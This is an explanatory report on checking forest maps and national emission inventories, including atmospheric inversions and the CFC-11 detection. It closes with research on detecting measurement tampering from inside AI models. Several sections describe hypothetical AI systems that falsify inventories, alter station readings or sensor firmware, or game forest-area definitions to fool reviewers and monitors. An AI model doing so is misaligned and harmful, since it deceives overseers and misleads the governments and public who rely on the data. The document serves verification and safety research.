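The correction is reliable only if people choose the sample plots at random, the operator does not know in advance which plots they chose, and someone actually visits them. The table shows what the invented case could look like if one of these conditions fails. The true loss is 5 percent throughout.

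| What happens | Missed losses found | False alarms found | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 40 | 10 | 5.0 ± 1.4% |
| Crews visit only plots near roads | 15 | 5 | 3.0 ± 0.9% |
| Operator learns the plots and corrects the map at 30 of them | 10 | 10 | 2.0 ± 0.9% |
| Crews fake 40% of visits by copying the map | 24 | 6 | 3.8 ± 1.1% |

All three failures move the estimate closer to the false map's figure. They also narrow the margin of error, so the wrong estimate looks more certain than the right one, and none of the three ranges includes the true value of 5 percent.

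If crews are half as likely to visit remote plots, analysts can correct for this by counting each remote plot twice. *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (Shirota, 2026) notes that this kind of correction is unbiased when the selection probabilities are known, even if the map's errors cluster in space. If the probabilities are unknown, the corrected estimate can still contain an error that its stated uncertainty range doesn't reflect. Adding more plots near roads would then only narrow the range around the wrong figure. Weighting also can't make up for places that crews never visit.

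Verifiers should draw the sample of plots only after the operator has published the map and its hash, so that the operator can't adapt the map to the plots. Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical global sampling methods for estimating area and map accuracy*, point out that people can now produce several versions of a global map within days by changing a model's settings. An operator who already knew the plot results could publish whichever version matched them best.

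When crews revisit the same plots for years, an operator who knows where the plots are can leave the trees standing there and clear the land around them. Germany's national forest inventory marks its permanent plots with buried metal stakes so that foresters don't treat those trees differently. An AI that plans the crews' routes or tracks their phones would still learn the locations, so people should plan the routes without it and add new plots each year.

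Crews can less easily fake a visit by copying the map if nobody tells them what it shows. A second crew can also revisit some of the plots. But many checks of forest maps involve no field visits. The three people in Slovakia worked from Sentinel-2 satellite images, which is much cheaper. Those images at least come from a different system than the Landsat images used to make the map, but an AI with write access to both archives could edit both to show trees that are gone. Ghamisi and colleagues warn that image changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. An outsider could use such changes to falsify the map, but people looking at the images would still see that trees were missing.

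Honest checkers also make mistakes. In Slovakia, two interpreters agreed on about 85 percent of the pixels on average. *Deep Learning‐Based Monitoring of European Hamster Activity* describes a review of 200 videos in which the AI seemed to have reported a hamster wrongly. In 16 of them, the AI was right and the human was wrong. When losses are rare, a low rate of false reports can distort the estimate more than a much higher rate of missed losses. If the true loss is 5 percent, checkers who miss a tenth of the losses lower the estimate by half a percentage point, while checkers who see a loss in 1 percent of intact plots raise it by almost a full point. Having several people judge each plot independently reduces both errors.

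### Destruction too small for the sample

Suppose someone clears 10 square kilometres of forest in a region of 100,000. Each random plot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in the clearing, so 1,000 plots would all miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. A 95 percent chance of at least one hit would take around 30,000 plots. Even if one of the 1,000 plots landed in the clearing, it would raise the estimate by only 0.1 points, far less than the margin of 1.4. If a frog species lived only in those 10 square kilometres, it would be lost even though the regional figure was accurate.

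Statisticians often deal with rare classes by dividing the region into strata and sampling the rare ones more heavily. *The accelerating loss and shifting dynamics of US tidal wetlands* used 2,028 sample pixels, with at least 150 for each map category. The map was right for 99.5 percent of the area, plus or minus 0.3 points. But it found 92 percent of the mangroves, a rare class, plus or minus 12 points.

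Sampling strata taken from the operator's own map are little help against deliberate hiding, because a concealed clearing falls in the huge stratum labelled intact, where plots are sparse. People can base the strata on other sources, such as new roads, mining permits and fire reports, and can follow up complaints from residents. Complaints don't help estimate the regional total, but one visit is enough to confirm that a particular forest is gone.

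A correct total can also hide where the loss occurred. Suppose a country has a northern and a southern half of equal size, with true losses of 2 and 8 percent, and the map shows 2 percent in both. A national sample gives the right correction, 3 points, and the right national figure, 5 percent. But if analysts add 3 points to each half, they report 5 percent for both. Mozer shows that checking more plots doesn't shrink this error if analysts use a single pooled correction. Each province or reserve that people want to judge separately needs its own sample.

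### Changing what counts as forest

An operator who can influence the definition of forest may be able to mislead people without falsifying any data. Druga and colleagues report that the area of forest parcels in Slovakia has hardly changed since the 1990s and made up 41.3 percent of the country in 2023. Over the same period, large areas lost their trees to logging, storms and bark beetles, but the parcels still count as forest because nobody has turned them into farmland or housing. Global Forest Change counts all vegetation taller than 5 metres as tree cover and records a loss when cover falls below half, whether or not the trees will grow back. A stable forest area and a large loss of tree cover can therefore both be correct. By one estimate, only 27 percent of the loss Global Forest Change recorded worldwide for 2001–2015 was deforestation, and most of the rest came from forestry, shifting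 agriculture and wildfire.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization generally counts land as forest if it has trees that can reach 5 metres and a canopy covering more than 10 percent of the ground. A country could thin a dense forest from 80 percent canopy to 15 percent and report the same forest area as before. It could also clear an old forest, plant an equal area of eucalyptus elsewhere and report no net loss. If developers reward an AI system for forest area, either method might be cheaper for it than protecting the old forest, and less risky than falsifying the map. Field crews checking random plots would confirm its figure because they would apply the same definition.

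Definitions can also make ordinary land use look like deforestation. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) examined 300 random points, spread across four countries, where mapped tree crops overlapped with mapped forest loss. At some of the points, growers had only replanted an existing plantation.

The best protection is for crews to record measurements at each plot, such as tree height, species, age and canopy cover, instead of just writing "forest". Anyone can then recalculate the area under an older or stricter definition and see whether a change in the figure came from the land or from the definition. *Natural forests of the world* maps natural forest in 2020 separately from everything else, so a new plantation can't offset the loss of natural forest in the total. Thinning can still go unreported, because the map's natural forest category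 includes naturally regenerating stands with signs of management.

Species lists have the same weakness. Paez Salamanca reports that ChatGPT still used an outdated name for the porcupine *Coendou vossi*, which taxonomists separated from a broader group in 2025. An operator who keeps using the old name can report the broader group as widespread after the newly recognised species has died out. A count of species can also stay at 50 while ten rare frog species disappear and ten common bird species arrive.

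Estimates of soil carbon gains depend heavily on sampling depth. When farmers stop ploughing, carbon often builds up near the surface while the deeper soil holds less than it would if ploughed. Carbon in the top 30 centimetres can then rise even though the soil as a whole has gained little or none, and only deeper cores would reveal the difference.

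## National emission reports and atmospheric verification under the Paris Agreement

Governments use forest plots, soil cores, and fuel and farm statistics to prepare the emission reports they file under the 2015 Paris Agreement. Each country sets its own target for greenhouse gases, and Article 13 requires it to report its emissions and progress in a common format. Diplomats call the system MRV, for measurement, reporting and verification. Verification consists mostly of experts from other countries reading the report to check whether it follows the rules. Scientists can also use measured concentrations to check whether the reported figures match what went into the air, but the agreement doesn't require this.

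### What a country has to report

The binding rules are in *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Countries negotiated the Paris Agreement under this 1992 treaty. Each member must submit a biennial transparency report. The first was due by the end of 2024, and the second is due by 31 December 2026. The least developed countries and small island states may decide when to report.

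The core of the report is an inventory of the greenhouse gases that people in the country emit or remove from the air. It covers energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste. For most sources the calculation is

emissions = activity × emission factor

The activity might be tonnes of coal burned or the number of cows, and the emission factor is the gas released per tonne or per cow. A country that burns 10 million tonnes of coal, at about 2.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, can report 24 million tonnes of CO2 without measuring what leaves the chimneys.

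All members use the same IPCC guidelines, whose methods range from default emission factors to detailed national models. A country may use its own methods if it explains them. It must also estimate the uncertainty of its figures and recalculate earlier years when a method changes, so that the change doesn't create a false trend. If it reports no number for a source, it enters a code such as "NE" for "not estimated" or "C" for "confidential".

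The room this leaves for a false figure depends on the sector. *Emerging reporting and verification needs under the Paris Agreement* (Perugini, Pellis and colleagues, 2021) gives uncertainties for the European Union, the United Kingdom and Iceland combined of 1.1 percent for energy, 34 percent for land use, 47 percent for agriculture and 52 percent for waste. A government that understated its farm emissions by a fifth would be well within a margin of 47 percent.

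Someone could lower a country's reported coal emissions by changing either the emission factor or the tonnage. A low factor is easier to notice because reviewers can compare it with the IPCC's default. The tonnage comes from the country's own statistics, which can also change for legitimate reasons. Estimates of China's CO2 emissions from coal have been revised often, sometimes by large amounts.

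### What reviewers may and may not do

A team of experts reviews each report. Governments and international organisations nominate the experts, who serve as individuals. One of the two lead reviewers comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The team checks whether the report follows the rules, considers the country's progress towards its target and identifies what the country should improve. It can ask for more information, which the country should make every reasonable effort to supply within two weeks. If the country marks the information as confidential, the reviewers may read it but not publish it.

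Reviewers must not make political judgements or assess whether a country's target, policies or financial support are adequate. A developing country can claim flexibility on some rules, for example by describing an uncertainty in words when it lacks the data for a calculation, and reviewers must not question whether it needs the flexibility. They can visit a country only with its consent. A first report normally requires a visit, but developing countries that need flexibility can choose a review from a central location instead. The rules describe the process as "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive", and reviewers often have much weaker rights than arms inspectors.

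A review team can find a wrong emission factor, a missing source or a table that contradicts the text. If the national statistics leave out a coal mine and the rest of the report is consistent with them, the team will probably not notice.

After the expert review, the country presents its report to other governments and answers their questions. According to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026), 37 countries did this in Bonn in June 2026, the most so far. Twenty-five governments submitted 148 questions, an average of four per presenting country. About half concerned policies and targets, and a fifth concerned legal and institutional arrangements. These sessions may help governments trust each other, but governments can't check an inventory with hundreds of entries by asking four questions.

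### Who has reported

By July 2026, 105 members of the Paris Agreement had met their mandatory reporting duties and 14 had not, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). The remaining members are mainly least developed countries and small islands, which have discretion over their reporting. The committee writes to governments that miss a deadline and offers help, but doesn't punish them. After the session planned for November 2026, 108 members would still have to present their first reports to other governments.

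Participation among poorer countries is better than these figures might suggest. UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) counts 91 developing countries that had submitted a first report by 5 June, including 27 that were not required to. The first hundred or so reports, submitted by April 2025, came from countries that produced about 75 percent of global emissions in 2020, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025).

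The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program describes it as the second-largest emitter today and the largest in history. The only other countries outside the agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement* (2026). The United Nations' formal notice to members, *United States of America* (2026), records that the country will also leave the underlying convention on 27 February 2027. Until then, the convention requires it to report an emissions inventory every year, as it does other developed countries.

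US withdrawal from the treaties doesn't stop scientists from estimating American emissions using other countries' measurements of the air. Without an official inventory, however, they have to start from other figures, such as those in EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database.

### How an atmospheric inversion works

An atmospheric inversion estimates emissions from measured concentrations. It starts from a prior, a map of assumed emissions and their uncertainties, which often comes from the country's own inventory or from EDGAR.

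The next step is to determine which places affect each reading. Henne, Brito Melo and colleagues (2026), in *From Atmospheric Observations to Validation of Greenhouse Gas Emission Inventories*, explain how Empa, a Swiss federal research institute, does this with a model that traces air back in time. For every hour of measurements, the model releases around 10,000 virtual particles at the station and follows them back for about a week. Gas emitted where many particles pass close to the ground would have reached the station. The resulting map, called the station's footprint, shows how much a tonne emitted in each place would raise the reading.

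The analysts multiply the prior emissions by the footprint and add the baseline, which is the concentration in clean air arriving from far away. This gives the reading the station should have recorded if the prior were right. They then adjust the emissions until the predicted readings fit the measured ones better, without moving further from the prior than the evidence justifies. In mathematical terms, they look for the emissions x that minimise

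J(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ (y − Kx)ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − Kx)

Here x_b is the prior, y contains the measured rises above the baseline, and K contains the footprints. B describes the uncertainty of the prior, and R describes the combined uncertainty of the measurements and the transport model. The first term of J grows as the emissions move away from the prior, and the second as the predicted readings move away from the measured ones. For one region and one reading, the solution is the same weighted average that satellite retrievals use.

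Suppose a country reports 100,000 tonnes of methane a year, and analysts give this figure an uncertainty of 40,000. Every 10,000 tonnes adds 1 part per billion to a baseline of 1,950 at a station downwind. The reported emissions would produce a reading of 1,960, but the station measures 1,966. On its own, that reading implies emissions of 160,000 tonnes. If measurement and transport together are uncertain by 3 parts per billion, or 30,000 tonnes, the inversion gives 138,000 tonnes with an uncertainty of 24,000.

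If the analysts had trusted the inventory to within 10,000 tonnes, the same reading would have given an estimate of only 106,000 tonnes. Researchers who suspect the official figures can reduce their influence by making the prior very uncertain. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* (Western, Redington and colleagues, 2022) estimated emissions of this industrial gas from eastern China. One of its inversions used a prior of 2,600 tonnes a year with an uncertainty of 24,300 tonnes, so the result depended almost entirely on the measurements.

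Real inversions use thousands of readings, and changing winds help separate one source from another. If a station receives air from France on Monday and from Germany on Thursday, analysts can estimate the two countries' emissions separately. If the same wind always crosses both countries before it reaches the station, they can estimate only the combined emissions. Perugini and colleagues suggest adding stations or, where that isn't possible, checking the European Union as a whole.

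The transport model can also be wrong. Emissions mix into the layer of air nearest the ground, which may be a few hundred metres deep on a winter morning and two kilometres deep on a summer afternoon. If the model makes this layer too shallow, it predicts too large a rise in concentration for each tonne emitted, and the inversion underestimates emissions. Comparing several models shows how much the estimate depends on the model, but they can all share an error if they use winds from the same weather analysis.

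### Gaps between inventories and the air

Atmospheric checks on national inventories began as research and are becoming routine in some countries. WMO, the UN's weather agency, has published its first guidance on estimating a country's emissions from atmospheric observations. It includes an introduction for non-specialists, technical advice on measurement and modelling, methods for quality control and interpretation, and examples of working systems. Inventory experts from the IPCC and the UNFCCC secretariat helped refine it at a workshop in June 2025. The guidance is voluntary. Henne and colleagues list eleven countries whose inventory documents already contain such checks, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, South Korea and Indonesia, and add the United States in brackets.

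The EU-funded project PARIS (Process Attribution of Regional Emissions) has been drafting annexes to the inventory documents with eight European countries. *Bridging Science and National GHG Inventories* (Walter, Manning and colleagues, 2026) explains that an annex sets the inversion results beside the official estimates and shows where they disagree. The annexes don't change the reporting rules, so a government can publish a large gap in the annex and leave its official total as it was, but the gap is then on record, and reviewers and journalists can ask about it.

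The Dutch and Irish inventory documents for 2026 include results from the project. The inversions put Dutch methane emissions 40 to 66 percent above the inventory. Henne and colleagues report no clear explanation for the difference. Natural gas, organic soils and inland waters are all possible sources, but some emissions from soils and waters may be natural, in which case they don't belong in the inventory.

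In Switzerland, the inversion agrees with the inventory for nitrous oxide, but for methane the result depends on the model. Empa's detailed inversion estimates considerably higher methane emissions than the inventory, but its results change with the resolution of the transport model. The coarser European models come much closer to the inventory, but they lack the resolution needed for mountainous terrain.

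A gap in Germany is much harder to explain as a modelling error. Reported emissions of sulphur hexafluoride from one point source were about 50 kilograms a year, while the estimate from inversions was around 40 tonnes, 800 times as much. Over a century, a tonne of this gas traps as much heat as 22,800 tonnes of CO2, so the difference is equivalent to about 900,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. CORDIS's *Process Attribution of Regional Emissions*, a progress report on the EU's research website, also reports that the project's measurement network detected previously unresolved point sources of fluorinated gases.

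When everyone involved wants an accurate inventory, such discrepancies should lead the inventory team to review its estimates, and some teams have done so. In the United Kingdom, inversion results for HFC-134a, a refrigerant used in car air conditioners, prompted expert reviews. The inventory team revised its assumptions, including how often people refill these systems, and eventually adopted a new model.

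*National greenhouse gas budgets reconciliation 2025* (Deng, Ciais and colleagues, 2026), the widest comparison so far, combines data from the first transparency reports with 30 global inversions, plus six more for methane. For most developing countries, these reports contain the first official year-by-year emission figures. The inversions run through 2024. The researchers intend the comparison to be repeatable, so that people can track whether countries keep their pledges.

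Deng and colleagues had to convert the inversions' figures for CO2 uptake into changes in carbon stocks on managed land before comparing them with national inventories. Inventories count all the carbon that managed land gains or loses, even when the cause is natural, and each country decides which land is managed. Scientists' global models count only the direct effects of human activity, such as clearing and logging. Perugini and colleagues put the difference between the two approaches at 4 to 5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, more than a tenth of the world's fossil emissions. Most of the difference comes from the definitions.

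Suppose a country reclassifies a remote forest as managed, and the forest absorbs 50 million tonnes of CO2 a year. If the country doesn't revise earlier years as the rules require, its reported net emissions fall by 50 million tonnes. Measurements of the air can't contradict the new figure because the forest absorbs as much as before. Reviewers reading the inventory are more likely to notice the reclassification than anyone measuring the air.

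Atmospheric checks are also weak for fossil CO2, the main cause of warming. Plants absorb and release so much CO2 that the contribution of a country's power stations is hard to isolate. Measuring carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, can help because fossil fuels are so old that their carbon-14 has decayed, but there are still few measurements. In Europe, honestly reported energy statistics are therefore usually more precise than any inversion. Atmospheric checks are best suited to synthetic gases, which have no natural sources.

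### The illegal CFC-11 emissions

The strongest example of atmospheric verification involves such a gas, CFC-11, and a different treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam until scientists learned that it destroys ozone. The treaty required countries to end production by 2010, with minor exceptions. The concentration of CFC-11 in the air had been falling since the mid-1990s, but slowly, because old foam still leaks it and a molecule stays in the air for about 52 years on average.

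Scientists can calculate global emissions from a simple balance:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount in the air / lifetime

With no emissions, a CFC-11 concentration of around 230 parts per trillion would fall by about 4.4 parts per trillion a year. The slower the observed fall, the larger the emissions must be. The decline slowed after 2012. In 2016 scientists were still asking whether emissions had risen or whether the air was carrying less CFC-11 to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it. In May 2018 a team reported that a rise in emissions was the likely cause, and that some of the increase probably came from eastern Asia.

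The global increase in CFC-11 emissions was between 11,000 and 17,000 tonnes a year, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019). One part per trillion of CFC-11 in the atmosphere corresponds to about 24,000 tonnes, so the extra emissions slowed the decline in concentration by only 0.5 to 0.7 parts per trillion a year, less than a third of a percent of the concentration. Detecting this took stable instruments and careful calibration over many years.

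To locate the source, researchers used measurements from two stations that often receive air from China, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both stations measure often enough to record passing plumes of pollution, and the spikes of CFC-11 in these plumes had grown since 2012. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined the readings with transport models. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen from about 6.4 thousand tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to 13.4 thousand in 2014–2017, an increase of 7.0 ± 3.0 thousand tonnes a year (one standard deviation). Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

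This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in any other region with suitable data. They concluded that new production was the likely cause, because old foam could hardly explain a sudden rise in one area.

An increase of 7.0 with a standard deviation of 3.0 is 2.3 standard deviations from zero, which would be fairly weak evidence by itself, but other evidence supported it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-governmental organisation, and the Chinese authorities had both found signs of illegal CFC-11 use in Chinese factories. Emissions of two related chemicals, one of them a raw material for CFC-11, had also been higher than expected in the same region.

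China promised a crackdown, and by 2019 CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen to 5.0 ± 1.0 thousand tonnes a year, 10 ± 3 thousand below the 2014–2017 level. (The later calculation gives slightly higher figures for the earlier years, including 7.2 thousand tonnes for 2008–2012.) The prompt response probably prevented any substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer. Some of the illegal gas is still in foam and other products. Eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in these products than before 2013, and this will leak out over the coming decades.

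### Why the source could be found

Whoever made the CFC-11 could hide the factory and keep the production out of official statistics, but they had no access to the instruments in South Korea and Japan, and China's government didn't run those stations. To falsify the evidence, someone would have had to corrupt the readings in both countries and in the global networks that had recorded the slower decline in atmospheric CFC-11.

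The analysis was also independent. For the follow-up, the researchers processed the readings with four inversion systems, and also ran them with each station's data alone. The readings are public, so anyone with a transport model can repeat the work.

Other conditions happened to be favourable. CFC-11 has no natural sources, production was illegal almost everywhere, and the factories were upwind of two good stations. The part of China that these stations observe well holds about 35 percent of the country's population. Emissions from a producer in the far west might not have been traced to their source.

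Atmospheric measurements can reveal a rise in emissions without showing where it came from, as happened with HCFC-141b, a gas that replaced CFC-11 in many foams. Western and colleagues found that global emissions had increased by 3.0 ± 1.2 thousand tonnes a year between 2017 and 2020, although reported production and consumption were falling. In the regions with enough measurements, emissions had changed by −2.3 ± 4.6 thousand tonnes. Those regions accounted for only about 30 percent of global emissions, and the researchers couldn't locate the source. The increase may have been legal, since old refrigerators release the gas when people scrap them.

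The network behind the CFC-11 finding had no stations in Africa, South America or much of Asia, so anyone planning to break the rules could look at a map of the stations and build the factory elsewhere. A global total can show that someone is emitting, but that is of little use under a treaty unless the source can be narrowed down to a country. Detection can also be slow. About six years passed between the start of the CFC-11 increase and the first published warning.

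### "The atmosphere cannot be deceived!"

This sentence, from a March 2026 presentation by Henne and colleagues, is true of the air itself. A factory can't keep the methane it emits from spreading, and a ministry that edits its statistics doesn't change the air at a station downwind. But people learn about the air from a record, which passes through instruments and software like any other.

In the methane example, the inventory listed 100,000 tonnes and the reading implied 160,000. The discrepancy comes from a difference of 6 parts per billion out of 1,966, or 0.3 percent. An operator could make the reading agree with the inventory by lowering it by that amount. If the operator altered readings only when the wind blew from the country in question, routine comparisons of clean-air readings with remote stations would not reveal the change. Measuring a flask of the polluted air at another laboratory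 could reveal it.

The analyst can get the same result without changing the readings. Raising the baseline from 1,950 to 1,956 parts per billion makes the inversion return 100,000 tonnes with the same stated uncertainty. Assuming too shallow a mixing layer or narrowing the uncertainty of the prior would also bring the estimate closer to the inventory. Honest analysts also have to choose these values, as they do similar ones for satellite temperature records.

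Henne and colleagues' requirements include unbiased and traceable observations, unbiased transport models and a monitoring system that stays stable for a long time. They also ask for open data and strict records of which version of the code produced each result. With these, a second team can change the baseline or the prior and check whether the conclusion still holds.

Storing air samples is another protection. Scientists at Cape Grim in Tasmania have stored tanks of clean air since 1978. In 2011 a laboratory measured HCFC-141b in tanks dating back to 1978, using an instrument that didn't exist when the oldest were filled. For gases that remain stable in a tank, nobody can change that part of the record by editing a file. The archive doesn't cover places or years that nobody sampled, and clean air from Tasmania reveals little about a particular factory.

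Even a flawless check of this kind would only confirm what people emitted. The Paris review doesn't cover ocean heat, the ozone layer or forest wildlife, so every country could file a perfect inventory while the planet became less habitable. Governments take up the wider question every five years in the global stocktake, where they compare their combined efforts with the best available science. That science comes from the monitoring networks, but the review process assumes that the monitors are honest and has no procedure for finding out whether somebody has falsified the data.

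### If one AI does all three jobs

People still do most of the work of national reporting. The UNFCCC's synthesis of experience with Article 13 found that between two and five governments mentioned using digital tools and automated systems for their inventories. More than 20 reported relying heavily on international consultants, especially for technical tasks, and many depend on a few trained staff. These governments have good reason to give the work to an AI system, which could read the guidelines, fill in the tables and answer reviewers' questions. It could also run inversions for countries that have never been able to afford them.

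If the same AI prepares the inventory, runs the stations and performs the inversion, the three results are no longer independent. The AI could report 100,000 tonnes of methane when the true figure is 160,000, lower the readings by 6 parts per billion whenever the wind comes from the gas fields, and publish an annex in which the inversion matches the inventory. Reviewers would see correct methods, complete tables and an atmospheric check that many countries don't attempt, so the false figure would be more convincing than if the country had published no check.

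What could still expose the false inventory depends on how many of these steps the AI controls:

| What the AI controls | What could still expose a false inventory |
|---|---|
| The inventory | The country's own stations and an inversion by another team |
| The inventory and the inversion | A second inversion from the stations' raw data |
| The inventory, the inversion and the country's stations | Stations abroad that receive the country's air |
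| All of these and the stations abroad | Flasks or sensors that people run themselves, and the global budget if the falsification is very large |

The third row roughly matches the CFC-11 case, if the government had been the one hiding the emissions. Foreign stations can still detect hidden emissions in that situation, provided that the wind carries the gas to them and the gas has few natural sources. They would be much less useful for fossil CO2 from a large country surrounded by forest. In the last row, a Korean station no longer provides an independent check on a Chinese inventory, because both have effectively the same operator.

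Copies of one AI model could distort national emission reports without controlling any monitoring stations. If thirty governments used the model to prepare their inventories and it tended to choose the lower of two defensible emission factors, all thirty inventories would be too low. Reviewers who used the same model to help read the reports might find its choices reasonable.

Cheap sensors could improve the situation in the last row. Zurich has had a network of 13 rooftop CO2 sensors, which cost 5,000 to 10,000 Swiss francs each and have a typical hourly error of about 1 part per million. A university or a city council could afford a few. They are less precise than a station like Gosan and need regular comparison with a better instrument, but they would give people readings that the AI had never handled.

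Governments have to review the transparency rules by 2028. The rules already require a country to say which institutions prepare its inventory. They could also require it to say which AI systems prepared the inventory, operated the stations and carried out any inversion, and to publish the raw readings. Outsiders could then see when a country's inventory and its atmospheric check came from the same system, though this wouldn't reveal a lie.

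## Detecting measurement tampering from inside an AI model

An AI system that reports 100,000 tonnes of methane when its stations' readings imply 160,000 has to work with both figures. It needs the true readings to decide how much to subtract, and the false ones to keep the inventory consistent with the inversion. Its internal calculations may therefore contain the true value, or at least some sign that the reported value differs from it. If people could find either one, they could check the system even where it controlled every instrument.

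Anyone with a copy of the model can look for it. A neural network turns whatever it receives into long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer, and whoever runs the network can record them. The numbers carry no labels, so researchers fit a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind calculates

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

where h₁ to hₙ are the activations. Researchers choose the weights w so that known examples of one kind score higher than known examples of another.

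A probe can only find information that the examined model has. An AI that decides every hour how much to subtract from a reading has to process the true value. But the AI could instead have written a short program a year earlier that multiplies every voltage by 0.98 inside the sensor. That program has no activations to examine, and the model that later publishes the data never receives the true values.

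### The diamond in the vault

The general problem is how to extract information from a model that has it but does not report it. Paul Christiano, who wrote the scenario of factories colluding with their auditors, described this problem with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center.

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. For each plan, it predicts what the security camera will show, and people choose a plan that ends with the diamond in view. A plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera passes this test. An AI that predicts the footage accurately may well represent both the theft and the picture, even though people see only a diamond in the predicted footage.

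One remedy is to train a reporter, an added part that answers questions about the diamond from the AI's activations, using simple cases where people can supply the right answers. But two very different reporters would fit those answers equally well. A faithful reporter translates what the AI represents about the diamond, while an imitator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. They give the same answers whenever people understand what happened, so training can't favour the faithful one. They disagree only when the picture is in place. If a forest had been cleared but the map still showed it, the faithful reporter would answer that the trees are gone, and the imitator would answer that they are standing.

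Nobody has a general solution to this problem. Asking the AI directly doesn't avoid it, because language models learned to answer questions from text that records what people believe.

Measurement tampering may be an easier case than most. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives two reasons. First, failed tampering can leave evidence. Suppose an AI is protecting a diamond in a vault watched by two cameras. If the AI hacks only one camera, the two disagree, whereas if it honestly fails to protect the diamond, both show an empty vault. Second, the cameras normally agree because the diamond is there, but after successful tampering they agree because the AI altered each of them. A model that predicts the footage might calculate these two kinds of agreement differently.

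Both reasons apply only when there are several measurements, or one as detailed as a video. The researchers call their optimism speculative. In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, they compare the problem with training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. They again expect tampering detection to be more likely to work than the general method.

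### Four datasets with known fakes

To test the idea, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four datasets of texts paired with measurements (*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, 2023). The researchers constructed the tampering cases themselves, so no AI tampered with anything in the study. They then trained a language model to predict the measurements from each text and tried to turn that model into a tampering detector.

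Each dataset has a trusted part, made of easy cases where the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted part where they sometimes don't. When every measurement looks good, a case is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if the outcome is bad. The detector's designers may use the texts, the measurements and the division into trusted and untrusted cases, but not the truth about any untrusted case, because in real use nobody would know it.

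| Dataset | Good outcome | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | A short program leaves a "diamond" in a list called the vault | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | The diamond is gone, but a hard rock and altered display functions remain |
| Stories | An AI in a story earns its target profit | An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and examines transactions | The AI fakes the website, the call and the records |
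| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition, which triggers three changes to it | Whether the rewritten text shows each of the three changes | Other conditions trigger similar changes |
| Programs | A program does what its description requires | Results of 5 to 10 tests | The program is wrong but passes every test |

GPT-4 wrote the stories and also judged what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there. The researchers describe the text-properties task as very artificial. The program task is the most realistic, except that the model sees the tests in advance.

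They measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Suppose three real positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two fakes score 0.6 and 0.2. The real positive scores higher in five of the six real-fake pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets about 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to give fakes higher scores.

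### Ways to build a detector

The simplest approach is to train a model only on the trusted cases, in the hope that it learns to recognise good outcomes and not just good measurements. Another baseline trains a model on all the data to predict the measurements, and relies on the model being less confident when good measurements have an unusual cause.

Roger and colleagues fit an inconsistency probe, a method they call probing for evidence of tampering, to separate trusted cases from cases in which some measurements look good and others bad. They then apply it to cases where all the measurements look good. If partial and complete tampering look similar inside the model, the probe should recognise both. A related novelty probe separates trusted good results from untrusted ones, on the theory that fakes differ more from trusted results inside the model than unfamiliar but genuine results do.

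Concept erasure removes information about whether the measurements look good from the model's activations before a probe is fitted to them. Suppose a model had only two activations, one recording whether all the measurements look good and the other whether the diamond is there. A real positive is (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, 0) and an obvious theft is (0, 0). The trusted data contain only (1, 1) and (0, 0), so without erasure a probe could separate them using the measurement activation alone, and it would then classify every fake positive as real.

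To prevent this, the method calculates d, the average difference between untrusted cases where everything looks good and the other untrusted cases. The diamond dataset has four real positives for every fake one, which here makes d equal to (1, 0.8). The method then subtracts from each set of activations h its component along d:

h′ = h − [(h · d) / (d · d)] d

The real positive becomes about (−0.10, 0.12), the fake becomes (0.39, −0.49) and the theft stays at (0, 0). These points lie on a line with the theft in the middle, so any probe that scores real positives above thefts must score fakes below thefts. Real models have many more activations, and the two kinds of information are rarely separated this clearly.

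Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model. It trains the model to predict each measurement using all the data, but to predict the overall verdict using only data that exclude untrusted cases where every measurement looked good. This is meant to keep the model from learning to turn signs of tampering into a good verdict. That may not be why the method works, because leaving out half of the procedure gave the same result on the diamond dataset.

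### Results of the benchmark

The methods worked best on the diamond dataset. The inconsistency probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, the novelty probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89, and concept erasure also beat the baselines. The methods performed similarly on kinds of program deliberately left out of training.

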